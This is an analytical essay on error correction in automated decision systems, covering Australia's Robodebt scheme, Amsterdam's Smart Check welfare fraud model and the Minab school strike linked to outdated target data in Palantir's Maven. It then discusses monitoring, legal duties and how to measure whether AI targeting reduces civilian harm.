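In 2014, before the scheme began, a DHS assistant director was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A colleague shared her concern but felt pressed for time. The pilot then showed DHS that, if its results held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging, according to passages that Self Employed Australia reproduces. DHS went ahead, and its 2016 briefings to the minister reported record numbers of reviews but left out the staff's concerns.

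In January 2017 a whistleblower listed five faults in Robodebt. For example, the software sometimes counted the same income twice after misidentifying an employer, and staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already supplied. A media statement called the claims incorrect. But DHS had recognised the need for a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation of some of the concerns. The Royal Commission also found that the minister, Alan Tudge, knew the scheme was sending inaccurate debt notices.

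In November 2014, before the pilot, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was separate from DHS, that averaging did not accord with the legislation. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DHS learned of this advice at the time. In 2018 DSS obtained further advice from the law firm Clayton Utz and again failed to pass it on urgently, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. DHS eventually asked the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that the government had no proper legal basis for debts based solely on averaging. DHS then withheld this advice from DSS for six weeks.

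The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, repeatedly reached similar conclusions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the method. The official who ran DHS's internal reviews told the Royal Commission that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). DHS rejected the tribunal's reasoning but did not appeal to its second tier, which would have made the cases public. As a result, each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case.

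The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, received many complaints in 2016 and 2017 and conducted two investigations, according to the Parliament of Australia. The Royal Commission found that both departments had acted to deceive his office, and that DSS had tried to conceal the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman's 2017 report left out the question of legality and so gave the scheme what the Royal Commission called "a veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). When his office raised the question again in 2018, officials replied that averaging used the best evidence available.

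The National Anti-Corruption Commission's later inquiry, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that a former deputy secretary had acted corruptly by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, but did not refer her for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

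The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed they owed money. These deaths were the most serious warnings, but they may have led officials to review only the individual cases and not the scheme.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government didn't announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. That was five years after the first legal advice. More data would have done little to shorten the delay, since payslips could settle individual cases and lawyers had already examined the method.

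### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city designed a model called Smart Check to take over the first step. It calculated a score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. If the investigators found nothing wrong, that was evidence that the flag was a mistake.

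Amsterdam wanted Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, to lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. The city also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that Smart Check chose applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

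The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The labels also depended on earlier investigators' judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices.

Whether the first version was fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
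|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the third. The city chose the second, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate than the fourth, because it requires investigating only the flagged applications. The fourth also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound.

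The false positive share is the share of applicants flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. With 53% of non-Dutch applicants flagged, the city could reduce their false positive share to 13.7% only if no more than 26% of those flags were wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. Equalising the false positive share would therefore widen the gap in the share of flags that are wrong, unless the city also changed how many people it flagged. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

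The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The developers then adjusted the training data. For people with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to past applications that were worth investigating and more weight to sound ones, and they did the opposite for everyone else. Most of the gap disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

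### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though published accounts disagree about the months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

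Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for the real population, where far fewer applications were worth investigating than in the training data. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily the bias.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourable results. It says the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than under the old method, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process, which left the city with no comparison. The register describes a member of staff checking each flagged application, but this can't show which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the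 model. If this was the only review, any comparison with caseworkers relied on applications from another period. The city could have avoided this by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

Chance may partly explain the disagreement about bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more. The standard deviation of the difference would be about 13, so a gap of 18 could easily be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, also 22% more, the gap would be about two and a half standard deviations and unlikely to be chance.

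In late November 2023 the alderman responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". Staff wanted about another year of testing, but the pilot's manager accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot had not met the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty".

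No pilot could meet that condition. Even if the model wrongly flagged exactly 10% of men and 10% of women in the long run, a test on 800 of each would measure the gap between them with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 7,000 of each, nearly nine times as many applications as the pilot had. The city needed to decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and how sure it had to be that the real gap was smaller.

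Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, had called for an end to the project in March 2022, before the pilot. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing everyone's data was disproportionate, an objection that a more accurate model would not answer.

The decision protected applicants from the model but returned them to caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people should be held to a lower standard than software. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the advantages the city claimed before the pilot.

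### Appeals as evidence

Smart Check's errors came to light because the city looked for them. Many organisations wait for people to appeal, and so learn only about the decisions that someone contested. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 applications, 200 people appeal and a tribunal overturns 180 of the refusals. The overturn rate is 90%, but the other 9,800 refusals could all be right or all be wrong:

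lowest error rate = 180 ÷ 10,000 = 1.8%

highest error rate = (180 + 9,800) ÷ 10,000 = 99.8%

People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, so the overturn rate on appeal may be much higher than the error rate across all decisions. But others with equally strong cases may not appeal because they are ill, have lost their payslips or assume the computer is right, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are sound.

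The office can estimate the real error rate by reviewing a random sample of the 9,800 uncontested refusals, much as a tax office audits some unflagged returns at random. The reviewers must look for missing evidence themselves, because a file that lacks a payslip may look correct.

A refusal may be overturned because the applicant produced a new document, not because the software or the staff made a mistake. The office should record why each appeal succeeded and count those that succeeded because of new documents separately.

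The tribunal's reasons can be more useful than its overturn rate. The 431 and 114 Robodebt cases, about one for every 700 people who later received a refund, are far too few and too unrepresentative to show what share of all the debts was wrong. But if the tribunal explains that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, its reasoning applies to every debt calculated from an average. One well-reasoned ruling was therefore enough to justify a review of the whole scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now advises all agencies whose decisions a tribunal can review to learn from its rulings systematically.

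### The parts of a correcting loop

A named official should receive all the evidence of error, and that official's success should not depend on the system's savings. In Australia, the evidence was scattered. The tribunal had the rulings, the Ombudsman had complaints, DSS had the first legal advice and frontline staff knew about the faults. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would help. They say that senior officials should hear about significant tribunal rulings, managers should respond to feedback from staff, and departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not.

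The owner also needs to fix a threshold in advance, so that nobody can explain away a bad result after seeing it. A very small test could have caught a failure as large as Robodebt's. Suppose DHS had decided to tolerate errors in 2% of debts, to check ten randomly chosen debts against payslips, and to suspend the scheme if three or more were wrong. The check would have led to a suspension about 99% of the time if 60% of all debts were wrong, and less than 0.1% of the time if 2% were wrong. Detecting smaller failures requires larger samples, and an organisation should set separate limits for the overall error rate and for gaps between groups.

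Reaching the threshold should lead to a suspension unless a named person gives written reasons for continuing. Groot Wassink had the authority to stop Smart Check and did so. The Ombudsman could investigate Robodebt and make recommendations, but officials could ignore them. A mistaken suspension delays the recovery of genuine debts. The government can still recover them after a pause of a few weeks, whereas a person who pays a false debt may be unable to pay the rent.

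Past errors still need correcting after new ones stop. The Australian government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. An organisation can make such corrections only if it has recorded which method produced each decision. It should also contact everyone affected, because the people who never appealed are the least likely to ask for their money back.

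The last part is a retest on cases that weren't used to make the correction. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fair on the earlier applications, and its problems appeared only in the pilot. The city should apply the same test to caseworkers if it tries to reduce their bias. A retest can also show that a repair worked but exposed another fault, as might have happened if DHS had stopped counting income twice but kept averaging it.

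The Australian government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. One was to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Parliament of Australia also describes a bill that would require officials to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

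### Legal duties after deployment

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. That category would probably include a tool like Smart Check, but probably not Robodebt's calculation, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The wording does not make fully clear whether this covers a model that stays fixed until its developer retrains it, but retraining can create the same loop, as in the policing and hospital examples.

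Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the company or authority that supplies a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to monitor it too. If these organisations have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents, including physical harm and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. They must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 if someone has died.

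The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Even then, the Act will not set a general error rate at which an organisation must stop using a system.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to gather feedback, handle complaints and correct the causes of faults. These duties don't cover decision-support software that Congress has excluded from the definition of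 a device. Incident reports also depend on someone connecting the harm to the software, which is difficult when an alert fails to appear.

A memorandum issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, M-25-21, governs how federal agencies use AI. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, and give affected people a way to seek review. They had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and the EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

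## The Minab school strike: a correction that did not reach the target database

Neither set of rules covers military targeting software, although a wrong target can kill many people at once. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The US target database still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. A recent satellite photograph would have been enough to refute this claim about the site's current use.

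Sources differ on the death toll. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gave a toll of nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. In September, the newspaper's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

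In April, investigators submitted their report to US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure in July to publish the report, but the Pentagon had not done so by late September. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility either. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Most of what is known about the Pentagon's findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose articles the Los Angeles Times carried, and the full report could still contradict their accounts.

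### How the school stayed on the list

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall appears between the school and the naval compound |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances are complete |
| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database |
| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the database |
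| February 2026 | The site enters the planning software as an IRGC facility |

The top row comes from Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, and the others come from the two Bloomberg reports. According to the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images and that an analyst told one other person the building looked like a school.

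The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks on images have historically not been connected to it. Congress's audit office said in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, but its replacement is years behind schedule. The military also knew that its target records could be old. In the mid-2010s, some records for Syria were 10 or 20 years out of date, and an update of the critical records for North Korea that began in 2017 took more than a year.

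Several later checks might have caught the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people normally review a planned target again in the last day or two before an attack. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who has only the old image has no reason to ask for the comparison, even though that is when it is most needed.

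A commander can also order an extra review, called target vetting, of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether Centcom ordered this review.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had shrunk Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the school. At ten minutes per target, one person would have needed about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to review 1,000 targets. Ten people could have done it in about two working days. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts about this site.

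### What the Maven Smart System did

Centcom planned the attack with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said that its AI systems helped staff process large amounts of information quickly and that people made the final decisions. No published evidence suggests that the software attacked the school on its own.

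Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and that the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on its AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials don't know why staff expected this.

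Palantir denies that the software was at fault. It says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding mistakes in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

Accounts of the language model's role in Maven also conflict. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that Claude has a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions.

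Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who kept the target lists. He adds that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That may be true of software designed to search for contrary evidence, but there is no sign that Maven did so. His article appeared in March, six months before the officials' fuller account. Both explanations could be true, since some people could have failed to update the record while others relied on the software to detect the error. The officials who blame over-reliance on AI are anonymous too, and some may have reason to shift attention from their colleagues.

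Before the war, Centcom could have used a known-answer test to find out whether Maven could catch outdated entries. Its staff could have added 50 former military sites that were now schools or clinics to a training copy of the system and counted how many the software flagged. If it flagged none, everyone would have known that they still had to find outdated entries themselves.

### Correct processing of a wrong record

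Software can process its inputs correctly and still be wrong about the world. If Maven copied the entry for Minab accurately, matched it to the goal of disabling the IRGC's navy and ranked it highly, the only error was in the entry itself. Comparing Maven's recommendations with MIDB would then have shown no discrepancy.

Monitoring for input drift would not have helped either, because the database entry for the Minab site stayed the same after the site changed. A stability index comparing the entry in 2016 and 2026 would have been zero, which is normally taken as a good sign.

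Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose five people review each target, and each would spot a converted school 80% of the time by examining a new image. If they work independently, all five will miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 such errors. If all five read the same outdated database entry, they will miss it every time. The form will carry five signatures in both cases. According to The New Indian Express, investigators found high confidence in the military classification throughout the process, which is what one would expect if confidence at each stage was based on the stage before.

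Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In a case like Minab, the difficulty is partly speed and partly that the approver has nothing to check the record against.

### Keeping the records current

Every entry needs the date of the newest evidence someone used to confirm it, such as the satellite image, and a note of what that evidence showed. That date would at least warn users when the information is old. A date of last review might not, because staff had reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, so its review date might have looked recent.

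The military could also let entries expire. Suppose 0.5% of military sites pass into civilian use each year. Among 1,000 entries last verified seven years ago, about 34 would now be civilian. If entries expired after a year, at most about 5 would be civilian. An expired site could stay on the list, but nobody could approve an attack on it until an analyst had verified it again. Experience with North Korea suggests that the military couldn't verify every entry worldwide each year, so it would have to start with sites near homes and schools and sites it planned to attack first.

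A link between the databases would have carried the analyst's remark to the people choosing targets, but they might not have read it. The link would also have had to suspend the target until a named person accepted or rejected the remark. Officials in Robodebt lacked this kind of authority over the system.

Checks against open sources are independent of the military's records. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school, and targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian, and the check flags 8 of them along with 5% of the rest:

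flags = 8 + 0.05 × 990 ≈ 58

Examining the 58 flagged targets at two hours each would take 116 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 15 analysts. Examining all 1,000 targets would take 250 analysts the same shift. The automated check would require far less work, but it would miss two civilian sites, and about six of every seven flags would be false alarms. An enemy could also put a false listing on a real base, so a flag should lead to an examination, not automatic removal.

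Hitting 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, which leaves no time for checks of this kind during the attack. But for fixed sites, analysts can do most of the checking long before. Examining the Minab site in 2024 would have taken the same two hours as in the last week of February 2026, and would have delayed nothing. Mobile launchers are harder because they may move before anyone has finished checking. Delaying strikes is also a military disadvantage if the first day is meant to disable the enemy before it can respond, but postponing the strike on one doubtful building would seldom determine whether that succeeds.

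To estimate how many errors remain, the military could draw 300 entries at random from its list of planned targets and verify them from scratch. If it found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows 10 wrong targets in 1,000. The military would therefore still need to check each target individually.

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that they have already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed. In June, the Pentagon also introduced an effort to use AI agents for this sort of check. Both need the test with planted errors, because staff who hear about the new functions will have more reason than before to assume the software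 will catch whatever they miss.

### Does AI targeting reduce civilian harm?

Minab is one strike, so even a clear finding about Maven's part in it would not show whether such software reduces or increases civilian deaths overall. Supporters can cite *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, from the American research organisation CNA, which analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and identified 12 ways in which the harm came about. It concludes that AI could at least partly reduce all 12. Earlier work by CNA (2022) also found many possible uses, while accepting that no solution would eliminate the problem. These studies describe what AI could do if militaries built and used it to reduce harm, and don't show that targeting systems already in use have done so.

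In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, and the news site The Intercept tried to examine the record directly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced an early version of Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017 to search drone footage for people and vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of the software's introduction. The third row is calculated by division.

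| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled largely because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

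The rise in the rate could also be due to chance. If the proportions in the bottom row were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, the difference would be about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Death counts vary even more because a single strike can kill many people.

The comparison also cannot isolate the software's effect. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny the designation. The looser rules would have applied for the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. According to Bot Mutiny, the military also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used private contractors more.

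These confounders probably push the figures in the same direction as a harmful effect of Maven would, so the software could have made strikes safer while the other factors made them more dangerous. The headline claim of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is that there is no evidence that the introduction of Maven reduced harm. That describes these data fairly, but they also provide little evidence that Maven increased harm. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish when the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

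Maven's effect on civilians can also be judged by either deaths per strike or total deaths. Its goals included finding more targets and attacking them sooner, so the extra strikes may be partly an effect of the software. If a tool reduces civilian deaths per strike by 30% but doubles the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). Supporters and critics could therefore each cite a correct figure. Whether the extra strikes were worth it depends on what they achieved, which civilian death counts don't measure.

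### Ground truth after a strike

A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar ones that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. But whether a given strike used Maven is classified, and may not even be recorded. When The Independent and Airwars asked about a strike that had killed a student, Centcom said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. An American official had publicly credited AI with helping to find targets in that operation. Airwars identified the student as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, aged 20, and describes his death as the first that any military has acknowledged from AI-assisted strikes. If Centcom's answer is accurate, even its own analysts couldn't make the comparison.

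There is also no agreed count of the dead. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the whole US campaign there has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces confirm five deaths. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and counts only those it grades as fair or that the military has confirmed. Including every allegation would raise the range to 244 to 407.

Gen. Stephen Townsend, who later led US Africa Command, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' claims were often "unsupported by fact" and that the military assessed every allegation in detail. Somaliland Current's *New data shows the U.S. military is severely undercounting civilian casualties* quotes him. A local report may repeat what an armed group wants people to believe, and an assessment made from the air may miss someone inside a building. The choice of method determines what anyone can test, because the military counts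 so few civilian deaths that nobody could detect the effect of a tool that halved them, as with suicides at a single clinic.

The official labels may also depend on the targeting decision. The Intercept cites experts who say that under the looser rules the military may count more dead civilians as combatants. Suppose software identifies four men in a car as militants, a strike kills them, and the military records them as militants unless someone proves otherwise. Without that proof, the record will match the software's judgement even if the men were civilians.

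According to Shabibi, during a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the commander on the ground called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were friends driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but whether the men in it were a threat is a separate question, and a high detection rate would not be evidence that they were.

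Official answers can also arrive late. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted those deaths, which happened in Yemen in 2025, in a report made public in August 2026. In other cases nobody accepts responsibility. News' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026) relays a Guardian investigation into a strike that killed two men on 10 November. A relative said they were collecting frankincense. Africa Command said it carried out no strike that day, and the United Arab Emirates didn't answer questions. An analyst studying American strikes wouldn't know whether to include the Somalia strike.

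Published results were already lacking around the start of 2021, when Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon had released no information on whether DCiDE, a tool for limiting collateral damage, had reduced civilian deaths.

Recording AI use for every strike would take almost no effort and would let analysts compare strikes made with and without it. But if strikes harm civilians 20% of the time without the software and 15% of the time with it, an analyst would need about 900 strikes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of strikes in Somalia after 2017, collecting that many would take more than 20 years. The Iran campaign produced enough strikes in a few days, but they would be usable for this comparison only if some of them went ahead without Maven and someone could establish what happened at each site.

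The military could test part of the claim without waiting for anyone to die. It could take an old target list, have one team review it with the software and another without, and ask independent analysts to check a random sample of the targets against new images and open sources. The better process would be the one that removed more civilian sites and wrongly removed fewer military ones. Critics would reasonably want outsiders to see the results. The test could cover only fixed sites, and it wouldn't show how many more targets commanders would attack once the software made choosing them easier.
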